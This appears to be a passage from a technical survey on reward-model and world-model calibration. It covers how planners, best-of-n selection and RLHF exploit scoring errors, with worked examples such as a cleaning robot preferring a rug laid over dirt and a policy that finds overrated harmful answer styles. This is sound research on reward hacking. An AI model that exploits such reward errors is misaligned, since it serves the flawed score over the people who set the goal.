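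| n | Predicted total | True total | True total if the totals are recalibrated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 4.86 | 2.49 | 6.98 |
| 4 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 8.55 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 8.98 |

When the planner has only one sequence to consider, the errors cancel on average. With eight, at least one almost always visits B, and the planner picks one that does. Recalibrating the totals maps 4.5 to 9 and 5 to 0, which reverses their order and corrects both the prediction and the choice.

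Steps in the same sequence share errors, as responses to the same prompt did in the second section. A score of 0.5 is right on average over all steps, but in a sequence that also contains a score of 0, every 0.5 belongs to state A. Totals would be calibrated if each step's score were right on average given all the other scores in its sequence.

Per-step averages can also hide a few important mistakes. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) examined three families of world models (learned simulators of an environment) on 26 Atari games. Most of the error in predicted totals came from the few steps where a reward arrived or the game ended. In one Seaquest example, replacing three imagined transitions around a reward with the real ones removed almost all of the error, while replacing three random ones removed little.

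The direct way to check totals is to carry out many sampled sequences from start to finish, which is expensive. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a condition that needs only single transitions. A predictor v of long-run value is Bellman calibrated for a policy π if

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R + \gamma\,v(S') \mid v(S)].$$

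Among states with the same predicted value, the prediction must equal the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, on average.

This condition applies to one fixed policy, and van der Laan and Kallus stress that it doesn't guarantee accurate values. For example, suppose all the data come from a starting state with a reward of 1, and every later reward is 0. With γ = 0.9, a predictor that gives 10 for every state is Bellman calibrated on these data, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but the starting state's true value is 1. Their bound on the value error includes a coverage factor that is infinite in this example. The factor equals 1 when the data follow the policy's own stationary distribution, which is the distribution Malik and colleagues assume.

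Van der Laan and Kallus also tested recalibration on logged data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. For a predictor they had trained fairly thoroughly, recalibration reduced the Bellman calibration error by a little over a fifth, but the error in the estimated values of policies by only about 2%.

Even calibrated totals help only while the planner samples from the base policy. Many planners adjust their best sequences over several rounds, so later candidates come from a different distribution. In *Back on Track* (2026), a robot's planner samples candidates close to an existing policy's actions because implausible actions produce prediction errors that the planner can exploit.

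### Optimised treatments with imaginary benefits

This failure can occur in a single decision if the optimizer can choose an option that was rare in the data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 management papers that fitted a model to data and used it to improve a decision. In 53 of them, the claimed improvement was based on a model's own predictions. Some defended this by pointing out that the model was accurate, stable or well calibrated.

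Bastani and colleagues construct a case where such a defence fails. A treatment can take any value between 0 and 1. Its benefit rises linearly to a maximum of 1 at t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at a treatment of 1. The past treatments were spread evenly over the range, and an analyst with unlimited data fits a straight line through the origin. Its slope is (1 + t₀)/2, so the predicted benefit is highest at a treatment of 1. With t₀ = 0.99, the predicted benefit there is 0.995 and the true benefit is 0, although the mean squared error on the past data is only 0.003. Splitting the data doesn't help, because every large sample produces the same line.

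They call this model well calibrated, but it is only approximately calibrated by the definition in the first section. Its ECE is about 0.012, and much of that error is in the top 1% of predictions, as in the third section's example of a faulty top bin. Each treatment has its own prediction, so recalibration with enough data would correct the error and lead to the best treatment.

Their other construction is harder to repair, because it works like the example of states A and B. An agency places refugees in location A or B, and in the past it has sent almost everyone to B. A person's outcome equals a personal characteristic x plus noise, whatever the location. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. Since x and "x if placed in B" are almost identical in the data, the penalty splits the effect evenly between them. The model then correctly predicts x for a person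 in B, but predicts x/2 for the same person in A.

For someone with x = −2, the model predicts −2 in B and −1 in A, so the optimised policy chooses A. The true outcome is −2 in both. In the past data, nearly everyone with a prediction of −1 was in B and had x = −1, and for them the prediction was correct. The policy changes who receives that prediction, and the model then overstates the average outcome by about 0.2. This overstatement remains as the dataset grows and placements in A become rarer, even though the model's error on past data shrinks towards zero. A second model fitted to new data splits the effect in the same way, so it seems to confirm the false benefit.

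Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee placement with 43 locations to see how large the effect could be in practice. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the models to place another 1,000. Each person's chance of employment depended on the person and the location separately, so no assignment that filled every location could change the expected employment rate. The model-based method still estimated gains of around 60%. An estimate based only on placements that matched the historical ones was unbiased but very noisy. The simulation shows that the model-based method can report a large benefit where none exists, but, as Bastani and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that real placement programmes fail.

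### Rewards in imagined states

A planner with a learned dynamics model applies the reward model to states predicted by the dynamics model. Some of these may never occur in reality, so calibration tests on real states don't cover them.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives an example from a simple video game called Shooter, in which the player's ship fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10 and a hit in the centre earns 20. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from the pixels around it, but the area it uses is slightly too small to include the bullet below a target, so it draws the explosions wrongly. One reward function that is perfect on real screens gives these distorted explosions no points, so the planner predicts no gain from hitting a target. Another could give the distorted screen 1,000 points and be equally perfect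 on every real screen.

Talvitie therefore measures the error differently. Start the model and the environment in the same state, carry out the same actions in both, and compare the real reward with the reward model's output for the imagined state at each step. If s is the real state and z the imagined one, the average absolute error in the predicted value over T steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|.$$

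The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and actions that don't depend on the current state, such as random ones. The bound holds even if the imagined states are wrong, as long as their rewards are close to the real ones. This suggests training the reward model to predict the real reward at each step from the imagined state at that step.

Talvitie tested this in three versions of Shooter, over 50 trials. The planner tried each action with 50 random sequences of 20 steps. When the dynamics model's view was too small, planning with the perfect reward function failed. The planner did about as well as with a perfect model of the game when the reward model was trained on imagined states and the dynamics model was trained in a similar way. Even reward models trained only on real states did better than the perfect reward function, but Talvitie attributes this to lucky generalisation to distorted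 screens.

A planner's predictions tend to become less reliable as it moves further from familiar behaviour. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) studied MuZero, which learns to predict rewards and values instead of future images. They compared predicted with true total rewards for every possible sequence of four or eight actions in three environments. The error was larger for sequences that the policy used to collect the data was less likely to take.

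He and colleagues then treated all actions as equally plausible in the search, whereas MuZero normally favours the actions of its learned policy. Planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three environments, Lunar Lander and Breakout. Restoring the preference for familiar actions helped, partly because it kept the search where the model was more accurate. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the underlying problem planner overfitting because the planner fits its behaviour to errors in the model.

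A large prediction gap isn't always a sign of planner overfitting, though. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated navigation task, and all of them overestimated returns by 2.05 to 2.56. The paper attributes this mainly to a value function trained to give high estimates, and it found no evidence that its gradient-based search exploited the model more than random sampling did.

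### The experiments behind the theorem

Malik and colleagues reported in 2019 that recalibrating a dynamics model improved planning on two kinds of task. Their theorem covers neither, because it requires a different calibration condition from the one they used. In both, they recalibrated quantiles so that, for instance, the outcome falls below the model's predicted 90th percentile in 90% of all predictions taken together.

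The first task was ordering perishable goods for a supermarket, based on sales of 100 products in Ecuador. A neural network predicted demand for the next five days. Each day, the planner sampled 5,000 random sequences of orders, estimated the expected reward of each from 300 simulations, and placed the first order of the best sequence. The loss was the number of units wasted plus the number customers wanted but the store lacked. The test period was June to August 2016.

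| | Calibrated model | Uncalibrated model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Units out of stock | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total loss | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

The simple rule kept the stock at 1.5 times the expected demand. Calibration reduced the loss by 18% compared with the uncalibrated model. (The paper's text gives 14%, which doesn't match its table.) The uncalibrated planner ordered too little. With calibrated forecasts, waste more than doubled but shortages fell by almost half.

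This task suits calibration unusually well. Demand in the test was the historical sales for each day, so the planner's orders couldn't shift it away from the distribution on which the forecasts were calibrated.

The second task was controlling simulated robots, whose actions do affect the states they reach. Malik and colleagues added a recalibration layer for each predicted quantity to an existing planner that used an ensemble of neural networks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the recalibrated planner came close to the best known result after about 180,000 time steps. They reported that it needed 50% fewer samples than the leading method at the time. On two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the original planner. The results are averages over ten trials of the highest reward reached so far, so they don't show whether performance later declined.

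The training procedure may explain why calibration helped here despite the theorem's narrow scope. After each trial, the agent added the new experience to its data, retrained the dynamics model and refitted the recalibration layer on a separate portion of the data. The calibration data therefore roughly tracked the planner's changing behaviour. A planner that works from a fixed dataset can't update its calibration this way.

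## How far can predicted and true return differ under approximate calibration?

A planner can overestimate its return because the reward model's scores are too high on average at some score levels, or because the plan favours the overrated states among those with the same score. Better calibration reduces only the first kind of error. In the previous section's example of states A and B, the scores were perfectly calibrated, and the entire error came from the planner favouring B.

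### A calibration term and a covariance term

Let S be the score of a state-action pair, R its average true reward, and e = S − R the error. As in the previous section, w is the ratio of the pair's density under the plan to its density in the calibration data. If the data include every pair the plan visits, the prediction gap per step is the average of w × e over the data.

To separate what calibration controls from what it doesn't, group the pairs by score. Let c(s) be the average error at score s, and $\bar w(s)$ the average density ratio there. Within each group, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

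$$\mathbb{E}[w\,e] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\bar w(S)\,c(S)\big]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(w, e \mid S)\big]}_{\text{covariance term}}.$$

Suppose a reward model for a cleaning robot can't tell a clean floor from a rug laid over dirt. The numbers are invented.

| State | Score | True reward | Share of data | Share of plan | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
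| Clean floor | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Rug over dirt | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| Dirty floor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |

The plan's predicted reward per step is 0.70 and its true reward is 0.50, a gap of 0.20. In the data, states with a score of 0.8 are worth 0.7 on average, so the reward model overrates them by 0.1. The plan spends 80% of its time in these states, which makes the calibration term 0.08. The other 0.12 is the covariance term, which arises because the plan mostly visits the worse of the two states. Recalibrating the score of 0.8 to 0.7 while keeping the same plan reduces the gap only to 0.12.

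The calibration term is at most the ECE times the largest value of $\bar w$. In this example the ECE is 0.02 and the largest $\bar w$ is 4, which gives exactly 0.08. An engineer who knows only the largest density ratio of any pair, 7, can use it in place of 4 and get a bound of 0.14, because $\bar w$ is an average of these ratios and can't exceed the largest one.

Calibration puts no limit on the covariance term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

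$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(w \mid S)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(R \mid S)]}.$$

The variance of R at a given score is the uncertainty that the scores don't resolve, as described in the first section. Reducing this bound therefore requires scores that separate the states better or a plan that stays closer to the data.

In best-of-n on one prompt, w depends only on the score, so only the calibration term remains, and it equals the third section's formula for the prediction gap. With several prompts, w also depends on the prompt. In the second section's example with prompts A and B and n = 16, responses to B with a score of 0.8 are 8.1 times as common among winners as in the data, while responses to A with that score are twice as common. The reward model overrates these responses to B by 0.5 and underrates those to A by 0.1. The covariance term is 0.15, which is the whole difference between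 the predicted 0.74 and the true 0.59.

### Calibration within groups

A reward model is multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, such as types of prompt or regions of an environment. Höltgen cites a 2018 paper by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues for the idea. If G is the group that an item belongs to, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s,\; G = g] = s.$$

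Multicalibration removes the part of the covariance that comes from differences between groups. If the average error is zero in every group at every score, a plan can't increase the prediction gap by favouring one group over another. The gap that remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,e] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(w, e \mid S, G)\big],$$

which is zero if the density ratio depends only on the score and the group. For the robot, calibrating clean floors and rugs separately would give scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and no gap. For best-of-n, it is enough to make each prompt its own group.

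The groups must match what the planner changes. Grouping the robot's data by wall colour would not help if the plan favours rugs equally in every room. A poor choice of groups can even increase the gap, if errors between groups had been cancelling errors within them. It can't increase the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, though, because splitting the data never raises the average variance within a cell.

Finer groups also need more labels. Höltgen calculates that if a set of predictions has an average error of 0.2, at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would make the error look smaller than 0.05. Ten score bins and 100 groups make 1,000 cells, so checking each cell with 500 labels would take half a million labels. He also objects that algorithms that correct their forecasts patch by patch do little better than predicting the average of each patch.

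#### Grouping predictions by what is at stake

Höltgen's own propositions group predictions by utility instead of by score. He considers d events, each of which happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), with a prediction p for each. Event i is worth $u_i(1)$ to the decision-maker if it happens and $u_i(0)$ if it doesn't. If the predicted number of events that happen is right within each group of events with the same utility, the predicted total utility is also right.

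The approximate version allows some error in each group. Suppose all utilities are positive and take $|U|$ different values. If, for every value u,

$$\Big|\sum_{i:\,u_i(1)=u} (y_i - p_i)\Big| \le \frac{\epsilon}{2\,u\,|U|},$$

and the same holds for the groups defined by $u_i(0)$, then the predicted total utility is within ε of the actual total.

For example, suppose a right answer is worth 10 on an important question and 2 on an ordinary one, and any wrong answer is worth 1. The proposition guarantees that the predicted total is within 60 of the true total if the predicted number of right answers is off by at most 1 for important questions, 5 for ordinary ones, and 10 overall. This bound is loose, since errors of 1 and 5 in the two groups can change the total by at most 14. A related proposition allows slightly different utilities within a group. If every group spans a utility range of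 at most δ and the counts are exactly right, the total is off by at most δ × d.

These guarantees cover one policy at a time, because a different policy produces different utilities and therefore different groups. With d yes-or-no decisions there are $2^d$ policies, and Höltgen points out that comparing them all this way would require predicting every event correctly. A planner that searches many plans has the same problem, since each plan may need its own groups.

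### How the gap grows with longer plans

Over H steps, the total prediction gap is H times the average gap per step. With a discount factor γ, the multiplier is 1/(1 − γ) instead, and w compares each pair's frequency in the data with its discounted frequency under the plan. The robot's gap of 0.20 per step adds up to 2.0, either over ten steps without discounting or with γ = 0.9.

This growth is linear only if the density ratios stay the same as plans get longer. If the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, any particular sequence of ten actions occurs on average once in 1,024 attempts. If each sequence leads to a different state, the final state of a fixed plan has a density ratio of 1,024. The ratio is smaller when other sequences also lead to that state.

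#### Errors in the learned dynamics

A planner with a learned dynamics model may also be wrong about which states it will reach. Its total error has two parts:

- the reward model's predicted return under the learned dynamics minus its predicted return under the true dynamics;
- the reward model's predicted return under the true dynamics minus the true return.

The decomposition above covers the error in rewards. For the error in dynamics, researchers use the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh in 2002. The version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) covers both kinds of error:

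$$|\hat V - V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

It compares the value of one fixed policy in two environments that have the same states, actions and discount factor, and whose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest reward error at any state-action pair, and $\epsilon_P$ is the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities for any pair.

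The table uses $R_{\max}$ = 1 and sets both errors to 0.01.

| γ | Largest possible return | Bound from reward error | Bound from transition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 49.5 |

When the effective horizon grows from 10 to 100 steps, the reward part grows tenfold and the transition part about a hundredfold, because a wrong reward affects one step while a wrong transition can affect every later reward.

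The transition bound is too pessimistic for long horizons because it counts the same lost rewards more than once. If each step has probability δ = $\epsilon_P$/2 of an error that loses all later reward, the plan is still on course after t steps with probability (1 − δ)ᵗ. The total expected loss is then at most 33 instead of 49.5 for γ = 0.99. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a bound that is tight including its constants and grows less than proportionally with the transition error. Since sharper analysis can't improve on that bound, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests changing the training objective of the dynamics model instead.

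The survey concludes that reward error is less severe than transition error, which is true when the two are similar in size. But $\epsilon_R$ is the largest reward error in any state, so it can be large even when the reward model's ECE is tiny, for example if the model is completely wrong about a state that is rare in the data.

The dynamics error grows only linearly with the number of steps, H, if the task gives a single reward at the end. For a final reward between 0 and 1, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the value error by the evaluation error plus H times the simulation error per step, where the simulation term is capped at 1. If this bound holds for every candidate plan, the regret is at most twice the bound, because the planner may overestimate the value of the plan it chose and underestimate the value of the best one.

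These growth rates assume that the dynamics error is a probability of reaching the wrong state. In robotics it is often a distance between the predicted and real states, which can grow at every step. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the resulting error for deterministic dynamics, but only if each step multiplies a small difference between states by less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9 and an amplification of 1.2 per step, which is above that limit, the regret bound in Song and Cai's *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) multiplies the one-step error by about 40 over 10 steps and about 1,250 over 40 steps.

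Such a bound may be a poor guide to the actual error. Song and Cai tested models on seven types of network. The fully connected network had by far the largest estimated amplification factor, 225, but predictions for it never diverged in three runs. Predictions for scale-free networks, which had a factor of 24, diverged in all three.

#### When some situations are missing from the data

The simulation lemma requires a small error everywhere, and a bound based on the largest density ratio is useless if the plan visits anything that the data lack. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, avoids both problems by treating rare situations separately. His model predicts what the environment will do after each action, and η is its excess prediction loss per episode, in bits, under the policy that collected the data. For any c of at least 1, let δ(c) be the probability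 that the plan ever enters a situation with a density ratio above c. If the return is always between 0 and 1, the error in the plan's predicted value is at most

$$\delta(c) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}.$$

Suppose η is 0.001 bits, and the plan has a 5% chance of entering a situation with a density ratio above 10 and a 2% chance of entering one with a ratio above 100. The bound is 0.11 with a cut-off of c = 10 and 0.21 with c = 100, so the lower cut-off gives a tighter bound even though it counts more situations as rare.

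A similar calculation bounds the effect of reward errors. Pairs with density ratios of at most c add at most c times the average absolute error to the gap per step. The remaining pairs add at most the largest error times the share of the plan spent on them.

Suwandi's regret bound adds the value errors of the chosen plan and the best plan, so the data need to cover both well. In his example, the data contain only a safe action with an average reward of 0.5. The model predicts this reward correctly but predicts 0.1 for an untried action whose true reward is 0.9. The planner therefore chooses the safe action, and its predicted and true returns match, but its regret is 0.4.

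### Bellman calibration and the error in predicted values

Van der Laan and Kallus bound the error of a model v that predicts long-run value directly. As the previous section explained, v is Bellman calibrated if, among states with the same predicted value, the prediction equals the average immediate reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Van der Laan and Kallus also express this in terms of the reward that v implies,

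$$r_v(s) = v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v(S') \mid S = s].$$

Bellman calibration means that this implied reward matches the true one on average among states with the same predicted value.

The decomposition also applies to value predictions. If we add up the discounted implied rewards along the policy's path, the predictions for later states cancel, leaving only v at the starting state. The average error in the predicted value is therefore 1/(1 − γ) times the average of w × ($r_v$ − R) over the data. Grouping states by predicted value again splits this average into a calibration term and a covariance term, and Bellman calibration removes only the calibration term. The covariance term is zero when the data follow the policy's stationary distribution, because w is then 1 for every state.

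An average error of zero still allows large errors at individual states. Van der Laan and Kallus bound the root-mean-square error across states, where $v_0$ is the true value:

$$\|v - v_0\| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\Big\{\text{Cal}(v) + \min_\theta \|\theta(v) - v_0\|\Big\}.$$

Cal(v) is the root-mean-square Bellman calibration error. The other term in the braces is the refinement error, the error that remains after the best possible recalibration θ of the predictions. It is large when states with different true values have the same predicted value.

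C measures how well the data covers the states that a modified process reaches over time. Before every transition, this process replaces the current state with a random state that has the same predicted value. Coverage at step t is measured by the largest ratio of the process's state density to the data's. The square root of C is the discounted average of the square roots of these ratios.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the largest ratio is 1 at the start and 4 at every later step. Then √C is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, and the factor in front of the braces is 19. With a calibration error of 0.05 and a refinement error of 0.10, the predicted and true return can differ by at most 2.85, where returns range from 0 to 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The refinement error contributes 1.9 of the 2.85, and this part would remain after perfect recalibration.

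An engineer can estimate Cal(v) from single transitions collected under a different policy. The estimator uses a model of how much more often the target policy takes each action than the data policy did, and a model of the expected result of each action. The estimate is right on average if either model is correct.

### Low average error doesn't guarantee low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error on the training distribution guarantees low regret. They measure error as a fraction of the true reward's range, and regret as a fraction of the difference in return between the best and worst policies. They call a data distribution safe for an error ε and a regret L if every policy that is optimal under some reward model with an average error of at most ε has a regret below L.

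A low enough error does guarantee low regret if the data give every state-action pair a positive probability. It is sufficient that

$$\epsilon \;<\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L,$$

where D(s, a) is the probability of a pair in the data. The range of returns is at most the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, so this threshold is never above min D × L/√2. With 10,000 equally common pairs and L = 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.000007. Fluri and colleagues show that the condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

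For any fixed error bound ε, however, some data distributions are unsafe. Suppose a policy with a regret of at least L visits only state-action pairs that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can give these pairs the maximum reward and be exact everywhere else. Its average error is then below ε, but no policy has a higher predicted return than this one.

In some environments, no data distribution is safe. If at least 1/ε bad policies have no state-action pairs in common, their shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them has a share of ε or less. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that could write harmful answers in many styles, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. If there are 100 such styles and ε is 0.01, any dataset leaves at least one style rare enough that the reward model could overrate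 it.

This failure can occur even with perfect calibration. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1 both to the 20% of the data with a true reward of 1 and to the bad policy's pairs, which make up 1% of the data and have a true reward of 0. Recalibration lowers the shared score to 20/21, or about 0.95. The reward model is then calibrated at that score, but the bad policy still receives the highest score at every step. The covariance term is at its worst here because, among the pairs with the top score, the policy visits only the overrated ones.

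Fluri and colleagues also derive an exact test for policies trained without regularisation. A data distribution is safe if and only if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Since the inequalities depend on the true reward, the test is practical only for small examples.

#### What regularisation changes

Fluri and colleagues also consider optimization with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the KL penalty in RLHF. They prove that if the data cover every state-action pair and the reward model's average error is low enough, the optimized policy has lower regret than the reference policy. They assume that the reference policy isn't already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included.

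This guarantee again fails for any fixed error if the data give little enough probability to the pairs that a worst possible policy visits, because some reward model with a low average error then leads to high regret despite the penalty. This probability threshold depends on the strength and form of the penalty. For RLHF with a KL penalty, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to produce. This condition is probably common, because language models spread tiny probabilities over an enormous number of responses.

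Training with a KL penalty can multiply a response's odds by $e^{d/\beta}$ (see the fourth section), where d is the response's score advantage over all the others and β is the penalty weight. At β = 0.1, a response with a probability of one in a billion needs an advantage of about 2.1 to reach a probability of 50%. If that advantage is a scoring error, it adds only a few billionths to the average error.

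The theorem allows scores of any size, however. If scores had to lie between 0 and 1, the penalty would let this response's odds grow by at most a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability would stay below 0.003%. Limiting the scores doesn't solve the whole problem, because there may be many overrated responses. If their combined probability were 0.01% and they scored 1 while everything else scored 0, their share could rise to 69%.

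Fluri's summary acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The proofs show that suitable reward models exist, but not that training would find them. We therefore don't yet know how many real RLHF failures come from this mechanism.

### A bound for RLHF with reward shift

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the prediction gap of a language model after RLHF. The predicted and true objectives include the same KL penalty, which cancels, so the gap is the average reward error over the new policy's responses. Their bound is

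$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]},$$

where both averages are over the distribution on which engineers trained the reward model. The proof requires scores and true rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite average of w².

The coverage factor $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$ is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in policy, with the policy factor taken at the prompt where it is largest. If these factors are 1.5 and 2 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the reward-shift bound is 1.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. An engineer could use the two factors to decide whether to collect labels on new prompts or on the new policy's responses.

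Engineers estimate the objective from a limited number of responses and often clip extreme values of the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues' full theorem adds a bound for the error from each. For 10,000 prompts with four responses each, a penalty weight of 0.1 and clipping at 10, the sampling error is at most 0.07 with 95% confidence. Testing on more prompts would reduce this error but leave the 0.3 from reward shift unchanged. Tang and colleagues note that the squared error in their bound is hard to measure, because pairwise preference labels don't reveal the true reward.

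Their bound combines calibration errors with errors among items that have the same score. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the calibration and covariance terms separately gives

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\bar w(S)^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[c(S)^2]} \;+\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(w \mid S)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(R \mid S)]},$$

which is never larger than the combined bound. For the cleaning robot, the combined bound is 0.225 and the separate one is 0.201, while the actual gap is 0.20. If the scores are recalibrated and the plan stays the same, the combined bound falls only to 0.20, but the separate one falls to 0.12, which is exactly the gap that remains.

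## Do the reward models used in RLHF meet the conditions?

Reward models used in RLHF mostly don't meet the conditions for trusting a winner's score. Engineers usually train them on comparisons, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparisons show how far apart two scores should be, but not how high either should be. So only the predicted preferences can be calibrated, and most published tests check these on fixed sets of responses instead of on responses that won a selection.

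### Scores without a zero point

The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For responses with scores S₁ and S₂, it gives

$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a predicted 73% chance if the scores differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 98% if they differ by 4.

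Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 0, p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.127. If we add 10 to both scores, the difference is still 2 and the loss is still 0.127. The same holds for any constant b(x) that depends only on the prompt x:

$$\big(S_1 + b(x)\big) - \big(S_2 + b(x)\big) = S_1 - S_2.$$

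The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and the training data can't determine it. A reward model may give the best answer to one question a score of 12 and the best answer to another a score of −3, even if both answers are equally good. However, the size of the differences between scores for the same prompt affects the loss. If raters choose one response over another 88% of the time and the model predicts this correctly, doubling every score would raise the prediction to 98% and increase the loss.

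The missing zero point doesn't affect which response wins best-of-n or the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which depends only on the score differences between responses to the same prompt. But the prediction gap is meaningless for raw scores, because the arbitrary constants can give it any value. A fixed threshold for showing answers to users has the same problem.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe their reward models' scores as "not directly meaningful". To test for gender bias, they therefore compared the scores of sentences that differed only in a gendered word.

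The free constant can inflate the uncertainty estimates of ensembles, which measure uncertainty by how much several reward models disagree. Suppose one model gives two responses scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 11 and 10. The models predict the same preference, but the standard deviation of their scores for each response is about 7. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, addresses this by penalising the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero. The penalty does this whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible, so a score of zero still doesn't correspond to any fixed quality.

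One way to give the scores a meaningful level is to compare each response with the base policy. Let the true reward of a response be the probability that a rater prefers it to a random response from the base policy. The reward model's prediction of this win rate is

$$\hat W(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(y) - S(y'))}}\right].$$

The constants cancel, and the prediction gap is now the predicted win rate minus the actual one. However, the win rate measures only relative quality. For every prompt, it averages 50% over the base policy's responses, so a response with a 90% win rate can still be wrong if the base policy nearly always answers incorrectly.

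A reward model can also be trained on absolute labels. The reward model in *SWE-RM* is meant to output the probability that a software agent's attempt at a task succeeded, so the first section's definition of calibration applies directly. Calibration doesn't in general prevent systematic bias in the average reinforcement learning update, although the paper argues that it does. For example, a constant score equal to the policy's success rate is calibrated, but its average update is zero, while the true reward would push the policy towards successful attempts.

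### The conditions and common practice

As proved in the second section, the prediction gap is zero if the candidates are independent, the selection uses only their scores, and the scores are calibrated on the prompt. Best-of-n can easily meet the first two conditions. The table lists the practical requirements for the third.

| Condition | Why the winner's score depends on it | Common practice in RLHF |
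|---|---|---|
| A meaningful scale | A score can match the true reward only if both have the same units and zero point | Comparisons fix the score differences but leave a free constant for each prompt |
| Calibration within each prompt | All n candidates answer the same prompt | Researchers pool comparisons from many prompts, so errors can cancel |
| Data from the policy being sampled | The same score can correspond to a different true reward under another policy | Many of the labelled responses come from other or older models |
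| Accuracy at the top of the range | With n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% | Few labelled responses are that good |
| Labels that measure the true goal | Calibration can only match scores to labels | Labels record which response a rater preferred |

Some teams try hard to keep their data close to the current policy. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh comparisons. But almost all of these comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters, and they found training less stable for much smaller policies, probably because the reward models had been trained on few responses from such policies.

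A policy's scores can also stay within the usual range of the comparison data on one goal and leave it on another. Bai and colleagues tracked the scores of a 52-billion-parameter policy on held-out prompts during RLHF. The scores stayed within that range on requests for help but rose into the upper tail on prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. One likely reason is that the crowdworkers who collected the harmlessness data tried to provoke bad behaviour and continued each conversation with the more harmful of two responses, so the dataset contains few examples of very good behaviour.

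Calibration can't correct errors in the labels. If 70% of raters prefer a fluent but wrong answer to a correct one, a perfectly calibrated reward model gives the wrong answer a 70% chance of winning. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement on the better response was 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model matched the choices of their company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

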